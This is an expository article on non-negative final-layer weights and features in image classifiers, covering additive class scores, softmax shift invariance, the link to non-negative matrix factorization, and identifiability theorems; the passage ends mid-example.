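# Non-negativity constraints on the final layer of neural networks for additive, interpretable features

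## The last layer of an image classifier, and where the non-negativity idea came from

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species or car models. The earlier layers turn the picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the penultimate features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get the score. A non-negativity constraint requires the weights, the penultimate features or both to be zero or more. When both are, a feature can only raise a class's score or leave it unchanged.

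Researchers adopted the constraint because they want classifiers whose decisions people can follow. A sum made only of additions is simpler than one in which large terms cancel. Many also hope that a network trained under the constraint will learn features with clearer meanings, such as a beak or a wheel rim, though training may not produce them.

### From picture to probabilities

Our example is a ResNet-50 classifying a photograph of a bird. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this network and other residual networks, in which each block of layers computes a correction to its input instead of a fresh output. This design made much deeper networks trainable, with up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

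The network's convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture and produce feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid whose cells record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each region of the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50's last convolutional block outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. The block's final step applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each value. This is the function $\max(x, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

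Average pooling then shrinks every map to a single number. If map $k$ has $n$ cells with values $M_{k,1}, \dots, M_{k,n}$, the penultimate feature is

$$f_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{k,i}.$$

*Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step to replace large fully connected layers, which tended to overfit. Averaging has no parameters to train, and it discards position, so a bird on the left of the picture gives much the same features as the same bird on the right. The 2013 design had one map for each class and fed the averages straight into the final probability step. A ResNet adds a layer of weights after the averaging.

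That layer computes the class score, which many papers call a logit:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{ck} f_k + b_c.$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is the class weight of feature $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a bias, a constant for each class that doesn't depend on the image. The product $w_{ck} f_k$ is the feature's contribution to the class score. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) writes the whole layer as $\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}$. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, $\mathbf{W}$ has just over two million entries.

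Softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Three classes with scores of 3, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores. The cross-entropy loss used in training is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class $y$. The loss here is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Training adjusts the class weights and all the earlier layers together to reduce the average loss, so a constraint on the last layer can change the features that reach it.

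A few collections of labelled training pictures recur in work on the constraint. CIFAR-100 holds 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes of objects and animals, with 1,281,167 training pictures according to Norrenbrock and colleagues. ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 of those classes and takes less compute to train on. CUB-2011 covers 200 kinds of bird with only 5,994 training pictures, but it also labels attributes such as a red wing, which researchers can use to check what a feature responds to. Stanford Cars has 196 classes of car and 8,144 training pictures.

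### Which signs are already fixed

A ResNet's penultimate features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are already non-negative. The class weights can still be negative. Constraining them to be non-negative makes each class score additive, apart from the bias.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and processes them as a sequence. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) notes that no ReLU precedes its last linear layer, so the features can take either sign. SemanticLens, the paper's tool for inspecting the units of a network, therefore counts every unit twice, collecting the pictures that gave it the highest values and, separately, those that gave it the lowest. Non-negative class weights alone don't ensure that features only add to a score here, because a negative feature times a positive weight still lowers it. The designer also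 has to make the features non-negative, for instance by adding a ReLU, which discards the information in the negative values unless the network learns to encode it some other way.

Preprocessing can reintroduce negative feature values even in a ResNet. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) fit new last layers to the features of trained networks. They first standardise each feature to a mean of zero, which makes below-average values negative.

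### Why a standard last layer is hard to read

The last layer of an image classifier computes only a weighted sum, but the first obstacle to understanding it is the number of features in that sum, which Norrenbrock and colleagues describe as "thousands of mostly incomprehensible features". Looking only at the features with the largest weights misses a good deal, because the evidence for a class is spread widely. Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 74.03% of ImageNet pictures correctly with all its features, 58.46% with only the ten features of largest weight, and 55.22% with those ten removed and all the others kept.

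Positive and negative contributions can also cancel. A class score of 3 may come from a single contribution of 3, or from contributions of +40 and −37, and someone who sees only the +40 will badly overestimate the evidence for the class. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) lists the signed weights of a small classifier for handwritten digits, and the lists for 6 and 9 nearly mirror each other. The hidden neurons $x_2$ and $x_3$ count towards a 6 and against a 9, while $x_1$ does the reverse. Such weights may describe what separates the two digits more than what either one looks like, which suits classification but makes it harder for a person to tell what the network found in the picture.

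The features themselves can also mix unrelated things. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined the penultimate layers of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and cropped them to the part that mattered for the activation. They then used CLIP, a model that places similar images close together, to see whether the crops fell into separate groups. Some units had one recognisable meaning, such as lines or the structure of coral. Others, which they call polysemantic, combined things with no visible connection, such as lipstick and boars, or shaggy dogs and mazes. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP stood in for human judgement here, but mixtures like these are obvious without a metric.

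The same problem appears in DINOv2, a vision model more recent than the ResNet. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) shows a unit in DINOv2's last layer that responds to several unrelated kinds of picture. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a concept a model uses need not have a natural human description, so pictures that look unrelated may follow a rule that nobody has named.

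The ResNet units never took negative values, yet they still mixed unrelated concepts such as boars and lipstick, so non-negative features alone do not guarantee that each feature has one meaning. If non-negativity helps give features a single meaning, it must do so through the constraint on the class weights, or through the constraints on features and weights acting together during training.

### Faces made of parts

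The belief that it might help goes back to an experiment with faces. In 1999 Daniel Lee of Bell Laboratories and Sebastian Seung of Bell Laboratories and MIT took 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and arranged them as the columns of a matrix $V$ with 361 rows, one per pixel. They then looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$V \approx BH, \qquad V_{i\mu} \approx \sum_{a=1}^{49} B_{ia} H_{a\mu}.$$

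Each of the 49 columns of $B$ (which most papers call $W$) is a small picture called a basis image. Column $\mu$ of $H$ lists how much of each basis image to add to form face $\mu$. Together, the two factors hold about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 in $V$, so the method has to find patterns that many faces share.

Lee and Seung ran three methods that differ only in their constraints on $B$ and $H$. Vector quantization lets each face use exactly one basis image, and the resulting basis images were typical whole faces. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any sign and requires the basis images to be orthogonal. Two non-negative images can be orthogonal only if no pixel is nonzero in both, so patterns that cover the whole face must mix positive and negative values. PCA produced ghostly whole faces, some of them distorted, and rebuilt a real face by adding and subtracting all of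 them. Many of these basis images had no obvious visual meaning on their own.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids negative entries in both factors, and its basis images looked quite different. Most of their pixels were zero, and the rest resembled mouths, noses and other facial parts, in several versions and positions. Each face used only some of the parts. Intuitively, this happens because no term in the sum can darken a pixel that another term has lit. A whole-face pattern that is wrong in one place therefore stays wrong, whereas a small part can be added just where it fits.

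In its most common form, NMF solves

$$\min_{B \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \lVert V - BH \rVert^2 = \min_{B \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,\mu} \bigl(V_{i\mu} - (BH)_{i\mu}\bigr)^2 .$$

Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed one algorithm for this squared error and another for the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(V \,\Vert\, BH) = \sum_{i,\mu} \Bigl( V_{i\mu} \log \frac{V_{i\mu}}{(BH)_{i\mu}} - V_{i\mu} + (BH)_{i\mu} \Bigr).$$

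The face experiment in effect minimised the divergence, though Lee and Seung found that squared error gave similar parts. The algorithms for both objectives use multiplicative updates. For squared error, the update multiplies each entry of $H$ by the matching entry of $B^\top V$ divided by the matching entry of $B^\top B H$. This ratio is never negative, so entries that start non-negative stay non-negative.

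NMF also worked on text. It produced 200 groups of related words from word counts in 30,991 encyclopedia articles, and it rebuilt the entry on the United States Constitution largely by adding a group about courts to a group about presidents and Congress.

### What carried over to classifiers

A classifier's last layer has the same algebraic form. If the columns of a matrix $F$ are the penultimate features of many images, and we leave out the bias, the class scores are $S = WF$.

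| Role | Faces | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How much of each component a picture has | $H$ | penultimate features $F$ |
| How each component acts on each output | basis images $B$ | class weights $W$ |
| The result of the sum | pixel values | class scores $S$ |
| What the fit aims at | the pixels themselves | correct labels, through softmax and cross-entropy |

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the transfer explicit. It treats the cross-entropy loss as a comparison between a picture's feature vector and one weight vector per class, and applies a non-negative function such as ReLU to both, so that no feature can cancel another in the comparison. Other designs constrain the class weights for a similar reason. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, likens one of them, PIP-Net, to a "scoring sheet". PIP-Net measures how well the picture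 matches each learned visual pattern, and every match can only add points to a class.

Researchers still hope that a last layer without subtraction will build each class score from a few recognisable parts, as NMF did with faces. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, object that convolutional networks use both positive and negative features to represent radar images, whose pixels are all positive. They think this clashes with the additive way people understand such images.

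The analogy is looser than the matching formulas suggest. A column of $B$ is a picture in which anyone can see a nose, whereas a column of $W$ is a list of weights, one per class, that shows which classes share a feature but not what the feature is. NMF grouped pixels that light up together, while the corresponding groups in a classifier consist of classes. The constraint does not require the classes in a group to share a beak or a wing stripe. It also allows a feature that responds to one whole species, with a positive weight for that species and zero for all the others. Even for images, Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity alone was enough to produce parts, and they expected objects seen from very different angles to need models with several layers.

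## How non-negative weights and features make a class score purely additive

Statisticians use the word "additive" more loosely than the researchers who constrain last layers. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines an additive model as a constant plus one term for each input,

$$h(\mathbf{x}) = a + \sum_k h_k(x_k),$$

where each term depends on one input alone. Every last layer fits this definition. The inputs are the penultimate features, the constant is the bias, and the term for feature $k$ is its contribution $w_{ck} f_k$. Anyone can therefore work out one feature's contribution without knowing the values of the others. The definition allows negative terms, though, so it also covers a score of 3 that comes from +40 and −37. A score is purely additive only if no term is negative, and that depends on the signs of both the weight and the feature.

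### The four sign combinations

| | Positive feature | Negative feature |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | raises the score | lowers the score |
| Negative weight | lowers the score | raises the score |

Non-negative weights alone leave the top row, and non-negative features alone leave the left-hand column, so either constraint by itself still allows a term that lowers the score. Only the two together leave a single cell, in which nothing can cancel. (A layer could also keep to the bottom right-hand cell, but reversing every sign turns it into the same layer.)

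Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much the hidden units of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the top class score on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. ReLU kept the units' values at zero or above, but their contributions had both signs, so a strongly active unit could lower the score. In early layers, a single channel often raised the score in one part of a picture and lowered it in another. In later layers, each channel's contributions tended more towards one sign. In the last layer, a feature can't raise a given class's score in one picture and lower it in another, because its weight $w_{ck}$ is the same for every picture and the feature is never negative.

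### What follows for a single class score

Suppose that all the weights and features are non-negative, and leave the bias aside for now. If the class score is above zero, feature $k$ has a share of it,

$$r_{ck} = \frac{w_{ck} f_k}{\sum_j w_{cj} f_j}.$$

Each share lies between 0 and 100% because its numerator is one of the non-negative terms summed in the denominator, and the shares of all the features add up to 100%. If two features contributed +40 and −37, the same formula would give 1,333% and −1,233%, which can't be interpreted as shares.

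Shares also put a limit on what a short explanation leaves out. If the five largest contributions make up 90% of a purely additive score, the other features together supply 10%, and none supplies more than that. In a signed layer, the missing 10% could be the sum of a positive and a negative contribution, each far larger than the score itself.

Removing a feature by setting it to zero lowers the score by exactly $w_{ck} f_k$, so it never raises the score. If the weight is zero, the feature has no effect on the score, which is also true in signed layers. When weights and features are non-negative, a group of features that contributes zero in total must have members that each contribute zero, whereas in a signed layer the members may have large contributions that cancel out.

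A positive bias adds the same amount to the class score for every picture. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the features' total contribution must exceed for the score to be positive. For example, with contributions of 3 and 2 and a bias of −1, the score is 4, so the two features appear to supply 75% and 50% of it, or 125% in total. Computing the shares before adding the bias avoids this problem.

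### Keeping the numbers non-negative during training

An ordinary training step moves each weight a short way against the gradient of the loss, and nothing stops the weight from crossing zero. One remedy is to clip it afterwards:

$$w_{ck} \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_{ck} - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. A weight of 0.03 that a step would move by −0.05 ends at zero instead of −0.02. If the next step is +0.04, the weight becomes 0.04, so a clipped weight can return as soon as the gradient changes direction.

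Clipping suits the weights because the network stores them between training steps. The network computes the features again for each picture, so the designer has to build the constraint into that computation by passing each value $v$ through a function that never returns a negative number. The same method works for weights if training adjusts an unrestricted number $v$ and the layer uses the function's output as the weight. The usual choices are ReLU and softplus, $\log(1 + e^v)$. Softplus is smooth and always positive, so its output can approach zero but never reach it. For example, it turns −5 into about 0.007 and 3 into about 3.05.

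Wang and colleagues list ReLU, sigmoid and softplus as options for keeping features non-negative, and report that plain ReLU worked well, partly because its exact zeros make the features sparse. But ReLU has no gradient below zero, so a feature whose input is negative for every image stops learning. In one of their networks, 86 of 512 features were inactive on all samples. They tried keeping ReLU's output while computing the gradient from GELU, a similar function that has a gradient for negative inputs. This helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did worse than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

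ReLU's zero gradient for negative inputs is a more serious problem for weights than for features. A feature's input varies from image to image, so one positive value is enough to restart its learning. The unconstrained parameter behind a weight is the same for every image, so once it falls below zero, the loss gives it no gradient at all. If the starting values are centred on zero, about half of the weights begin in this state. Clipping and softplus both avoid the problem, though softplus never produces exact zeros. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a ReLU with a raised threshold, $\max(v - \alpha, 0)$, to get more exact zeros.

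Unlike these methods, which change the classifier, *Multi-Head Explainer* (Sun and Liò, 2025) changes only the explanation. It splits a network's weights into positive and negative parts and reduces the negative ones when it maps the important regions of an image. The maps become sharper, but the negative weights remain in the network and still affect its scores, so a map that leaves them out omits part of the calculation. A constrained layer avoids this problem because it has no negative weights.

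### A shift that softmax ignores

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so many sets of weights give the same probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026) state in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights changes all class scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The vector's entries can differ across features.

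That freedom is enough to remove every negative weight. For each feature, take its lowest weight across the classes, $m_k = \min_c w_{ck}$, and subtract it from all of that feature's weights. The new weights $w'_{ck} = w_{ck} - m_k$ are all zero or more, and the new class scores are

$$s'_c = \sum_k (w_{ck} - m_k) f_k + b_c = s_c - \sum_k m_k f_k.$$

The last sum varies from picture to picture but doesn't depend on the class $c$, so it shifts every class score for a given picture by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. Subtracting the lowest bias from every bias makes the biases non-negative too.

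Since a ResNet's features are never negative, every ResNet classifier has a counterpart with purely additive class scores and identical probabilities for every picture. If features can be negative, as in a vision transformer, each feature $f$ with weight $w$ is first split into two non-negative ones, $\max(f, 0)$ with weight $w$ and $\max(-f, 0)$ with weight $-w$. Subtracting the lowest weights as before then makes every weight non-negative. This doubles the number of features but doesn't change the probabilities.

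An example classifier has two features, stripes and mane, and two classes, zebra and horse. One picture has a value of 2 for stripes and 1 for mane. With zebra weights of 1.0 and 0.2, the zebra score is $2 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2.2$. With horse weights of −1.0 and 0.8, the horse score is −1.2. Subtracting each feature's lowest weight (−1.0 for stripes and 0.2 for mane) from that feature's weights in both classes gives the second row of the table. Adding 1 to every weight in the second row gives the third.

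| Version | Zebra weights (stripes, mane) | Horse weights (stripes, mane) | Zebra score | Horse score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0, 0.2 | −1.0, 0.8 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 3.4 |
| Lowest weight subtracted | 2.0, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Then 1 added throughout | 3.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

All three versions give the zebra a probability of 96.8% and agree on every other picture, but their explanations differ considerably. In the original, stripes lower the horse score. After the subtraction they have no effect on it, and in the third version they supply 2.0 of its 3.6 points, or 56%. Even in the zebra score, which had no negative terms to begin with, the mane's share goes from 9% to zero and then to 14%. The shares are exact for each score, but the choice of score is partly a matter of convention.

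The problem also arises outside the last layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider maps that show how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can completely change such a map without changing any probability. They conclude that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own". That may be too strong for a layer where another rule determines the shift, but the user then needs to know that rule.

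### Comparing two classes

The quantity that stays the same in all three versions is the difference between the class scores:

$$s_{\text{zebra}} - s_{\text{horse}} = \sum_k (w_{\text{zebra},k} - w_{\text{horse},k})\, f_k.$$

Here stripes contribute +4.0 and the mane −0.6, whichever row of the table we use. The mane favours the horse, so it counts against the zebra even when no weight is negative. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Softmax regression* show that with two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two classes' weights. A non-negativity constraint removes negative contributions from each class's score, but a feature can still count against a class when the scores are compared.

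Removing a feature can lower a class's score yet raise its probability. In the third version, removing the mane lowers the zebra score from 7.0 to 6.0, as it must in a purely additive layer. The horse score falls further, from 3.6 to 2.0, so the gap widens to 4.0 and the zebra's probability rises to 98.2%. In the second version, the mane has zero weight for the zebra, so removing it leaves the zebra score unchanged but raises the zebra's probability by the same amount.

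With more than two classes, differentiating the logarithm of the softmax probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial f_k} = w_{ck} - \sum_j p_j w_{jk}.$$

Strengthening a feature makes class $c$ more probable only if the feature's weight for $c$ is above the average of its weights for all classes, where each class counts in proportion to its current probability. For example, a weight of 0.5 raises a class's probability if the other likely classes have weights of 0.1, but lowers it if they have weights of 0.9. Because the average lies between the lowest and highest weights, strengthening any feature whose weights are not all equal makes some classes less probable, whatever the signs of the weights.

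*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows the same problem in models whose terms can be curves instead of straight lines. It plots six toy models with one feature and three classes. The six models make identical predictions, even though the class curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. A last layer is the special case in which every curve is a straight line with slope $w_{ck}$.

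Zhang and colleagues modelled all live births in the United States in 2011, with one class for infants who lived and eleven for causes of death. The usual convention sets the "alive" score to zero, which is itself a shift. Under this convention, all eleven curves fell as birthweight rose towards 3,000 grams, which misled a medical expert, who asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause. The researchers then chose a different shift for each feature, so that a class's curve rises or falls with its average predicted probability. The model's predictions stayed the same, but the new curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents.

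For the zebra and the horse, their method would centre each feature's weights on zero. Stripes would get 1.0 for the zebra and −1.0 for the horse, and the mane −0.3 and 0.3. The signs show which class each feature favours, and the gap between the two class scores is again 3.4. But half of the weights are now negative, so the scores are no longer purely additive. Designers will generally choose different weights for the same classifier depending on whether they want scores without subtraction or signs that follow the probabilities.

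If a feature has a positive weight for one class and zero for all the others, its contribution to that class's score equals its contribution to the comparison with any rival. Stripes in the second version are an example, contributing 4.0 to both. The more zeros a non-negative layer has, the more often a single-class explanation is also correct for a comparison. When many classes share a feature, the user has to check the rivals' weights as well. A test that removes features or covers parts of a picture should record the change in probability or accuracy, as Srinivas and Fleuret recommend, because the score of a single class may change in the opposite direction.

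### Why ordinary training leaves negative weights

Some of the negative weights in a standard last layer are there because of how training starts. For one picture, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\, f_k,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the $y_c$, so the gradients for one feature add up to zero across the classes. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this rule from the fact that softmax ignores a common shift. A step of plain gradient descent can lower a feature's weight for the horse and raise it for the zebra, but it can't change the sum of the two.

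*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) studies such conserved quantities in general, including those of a classification layer with cross-entropy. According to the paper, the conserved sum shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. If the layer starts with small random weights, each feature's weights will then add up to roughly zero, so a feature can't have positive weights for some classes without negative ones for others. The −1.0 for the horse may reflect this balance as much as anything the network learned about horses. The rule is less reliable for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the sum can drift.

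The loss does not depend on the common level of the scores. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) says there is "no training pressure" for that level to follow anything in the picture. A penalty on the size of the weights does depend on it and, according to the University of Edinburgh notes, makes the best setting unique. Without a sign constraint, the centred weights have the smallest sum of squares (2.18 in the zebra example). If the weights have to be non-negative, subtracting the lowest weight from all of them gives the smallest sum (4.36), since adding anything more only increases the total. Weight decay on a non-negative layer thus tends to pull each feature's lowest weight to zero. This settles the shares by the size of the weights, but other shares would fit the classifier's predictions equally well.

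The shift can also make the weights much less sparse. Suppose a feature counts against one class out of 1,000, with a weight of −1 for that class and zero for the others. Subtracting the minimum gives that class a weight of zero and each of the other 999 a weight of 1, so one nonzero weight becomes 999. Although the constraint alone does not limit the probabilities the classifier can produce, it can therefore restrict the classifier once the designer also limits the number of nonzero weights or extends the constraint to earlier layers.

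### Probabilities without softmax

The whole caveat comes from the exponentials in softmax. If the class scores are non-negative and at least one is above zero, a layer can divide each score by their sum instead:

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_j s_j} = \sum_k \frac{w_{ck} f_k}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Each feature now supplies a definite, non-negative part of the probability. With scores of 4.0 and 0.6, the zebra gets 87%, all of it from stripes, and the horse gets 13%, all from the mane. Adding 1 to every weight, which made no difference under softmax, now lowers the zebra's probability to 66%. Because the shift changes the classifier, the training data can be used to distinguish the two versions. Doubling every score still leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it also leaves each feature's share unchanged. The original weights would give the zebra 220% and the horse −120%, so this rule requires non-negative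 scores.

A feature can't subtract from a class's score, but it can still lower the class's percentage by adding to other classes' scores, because the layer divides each score by the total. For example, removing the mane raises the zebra from 87% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues describe an ideal case where even the division is unnecessary. They suppose that each labelled class consists of finer hidden classes, as "dog" consists of breeds, and that no hidden class belongs to two labels. In their solution, the feature for hidden class $k$ is $P(k \mid x)/\sqrt{P(k)}$, where $P(k \mid x)$ is its probability given the picture and $P(k)$ is its overall frequency. The weight is $\sqrt{P(k)}$ for the label that contains it and zero for every other label. The square roots cancel, so each hidden class adds $P(k \mid x)$ to its label's score. If a picture is a spaniel with probability 0.6, a terrier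 with 0.3 and a cat with 0.1, the score for "dog" is 0.9, which is already its probability. However, Wang and colleagues train actual classifiers with a non-negative cross-entropy loss that keeps the exponentials, so adding the same amount to a feature's weights for every class still leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in any other softmax layer.

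## Mathematical results on whether the learned features are unique

The shift that softmax ignores changes the class weights and leaves the features alone, but the features can change too. If the class scores of many pictures are $S = WF$ and $A$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$WF = (WA^{-1})(AF).$$

A network with the mixed features $AF$ and the weights $WA^{-1}$ gives each picture the same scores as a network with features $F$ and weights $W$, because $WA^{-1}AF = WF$. Suppose one network has a feature $s$ for stripes and a feature $m$ for the mane, with zebra weights of 1.0 and 0.2. A second network could have the features $s+m$ and $s-m$ with zebra weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because $0.6(s+m) + 0.4(s-m) = 1.0s + 0.2m$. Both networks have the same loss, so whether a person finds a stripe detector or a mixture depends on which solution training reached.

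Features are identifiable if any two best solutions differ only in the order and scale of the features, which don't affect what a feature responds to. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves a weaker property for a broad family of discriminative models, which is that any two best solutions are linear transformations of each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) extends this kind of result to supervised classifiers, under assumptions about how pictures cluster around their classes. The features then contain the hidden variables behind the data, but a single variable may be spread over all the features.

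### Rotations and unambiguous pictures

Wang and colleagues study the problem mainly in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. Training makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and adjusts the network so that the copies get similar features and different pictures get dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity is the inner product $f(x)^\top f(x')$. Rotating all the feature vectors by the same matrix $R$ leaves it unchanged:

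$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R\, f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x').$$

Any unconstrained loss that depends only on inner products or distances between feature vectors therefore has a whole family of equally good solutions.

Their example of how non-negativity helps uses two pictures with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 30 degrees preserves their inner products but gives about (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and the −0.5 violates the constraint. The only change that preserves the inner products and keeps every entry non-negative is the permutation that swaps the two features.

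In this example, the zeros prevent the features from being rotated. Two pictures with features (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) can be rotated together by up to 37 degrees in either direction before any value becomes negative. Non-negativity removes the freedom to rotate only if some pictures lack some features entirely.

Wang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes conditions that guarantee those zeros. It assumes that the pictures come from $m$ hidden classes of the kind described earlier, which the paper calls latent classes, and that the two pictures in a training pair are drawn independently from the same latent class. It also assumes that every latent class $c$ has at least one picture $x$ that belongs only to that class, so that $P(c \mid x) = 1$. With $m$ non-negative features, one particular contrastive loss then has a single best solution, apart from the order of the features. The features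 in that solution are the same rescaled probabilities as in their ideal classifier, $P(c_k \mid x)/\sqrt{P(c_k)}$. If every picture belongs to just one latent class, only one feature is active for each picture.

The loss in the theorem is equivalent to a non-negative matrix factorization. The matrix contains how often each two pictures form a training pair, and both factors are made from the same features. Any other exact solution must therefore be the one above multiplied by an orthogonal matrix $T$, which can only rotate or reflect it. A picture that belongs to one latent class has one nonzero feature, so multiplying its features by $T$ gives a multiple of one row of $T$. The new features must also be non-negative, so that row can't contain negative numbers. Every latent class has such a picture, so all of $T$ is non-negative. Its rows are also orthogonal, so no two of them can be nonzero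 in the same column. Each row therefore has one nonzero entry, and $T$ only reorders the features.

The assumptions are stricter than they look. Two crops of one spaniel photograph have more in common than two random photographs of spaniels, so they are not independent draws from the class "spaniel". Wang and colleagues answer that the latent classes can be finer, even down to one class per photograph. But the theorem requires a feature for every latent class, and a network with 512 features cannot have one for every photograph.

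With more features than latent classes, the learned features are not unique, though the ambiguity is milder. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the spare features at zero, but a network could also replace one feature with two copies of it, scaled by 0.6 and 0.8. The inner products stay the same because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, and both copies respond to the same pictures.

Wang and colleagues also looked for unambiguous pictures in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. About 70% of the pictures activated fewer than 20 features, but none activated only one. The lowest count was two, in 16 pictures. They consider the assumption approximately true and attribute the difference to noisy training, but the theorem applies only when the assumption holds exactly.

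### When NMF finds the true parts

The same question arose for ordinary NMF soon after the experiment with faces. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, treat each image as a point with one coordinate per pixel. The basis images span a cone that must contain all these points and stay within the region where every coordinate is non-negative. If every pixel of every image is above zero, the points lie well inside that region and many cones fit. For example, a basis of single lit pixels could rebuild the images exactly, and so could a basis of single lit pixels on a faint uniform grey.

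Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF recovers the true parts if the images obey three rules:

- Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative amounts.
- Each part, in each of its positions, has a pixel that lights up for it and for nothing else.
- The collection contains every combination of the parts' positions.

The third rule matters because NMF can't separate parts that always occur together. If a figure's left arm were up exactly when its right arm was up, a single basis image showing both raised arms would fit the data just as well as two separate ones.

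Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on 256 drawings of a stick figure, each 32 by 32 pixels, with a fixed torso and four limbs that each take four positions. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) found all 16 limb positions, but faint traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the theory's conditions because it never moves. Every drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm images reproduces the drawings just as accurately as keeping the torso separate.

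Real data sometimes come close to meeting the conditions. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, consider them plausible for text, where some words belong to a single topic and most documents cover few topics. They factored the word counts of 9,394 documents with every number of topics from 1 to 100, and could certify each result as a unique factorization of the approximated counts, but not of the original counts. Photographs of faces have few dark pixels, and Gillis and Rajkó name them as a case where the necessary sparsity isn't natural. These results therefore don't explain why Lee and Seung's factorization split faces into parts.

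### Weaker conditions for a single feature

Hu and colleagues apply this theory to a classifier's last layer. They describe the layer as a factorization of the labels,

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; F \ge 0} \lVert Y - WF \rVert^2,$$

where $Y$ has one row per class and one column per picture. Each column is one-hot, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Instead of asking for all the features to be unique, they use results by Gillis and Rajkó that can establish uniqueness for one feature at a time.

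One condition, called a selective window, requires a class whose only nonzero weight is for the feature in question. The class's row in $Y$ is then a multiple of that feature's values, so the feature appears unmixed in the data. Hu and colleagues compare this with Wang and colleagues' unambiguous pictures and point out that one such class is enough. The comparison is not exact, because the class helps to determine the feature's values, whereas a picture that activates only one feature helps to determine that feature's class weights.

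The other condition concerns zeros. In Hu and colleagues' short version, the feature needs zero weight for at least $r-1$ classes, where $r$ is the rank of $Y$. That many zeros are not enough, as an example from Gillis and Rajkó demonstrates. Its matrix has rank 3 and the columns (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2). With $a = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, $b = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1, 1, 2)$ as components, the columns are

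$$\text{first: } a + b, \qquad \text{second: } 2a + c, \qquad \text{third: } 2b + c.$$

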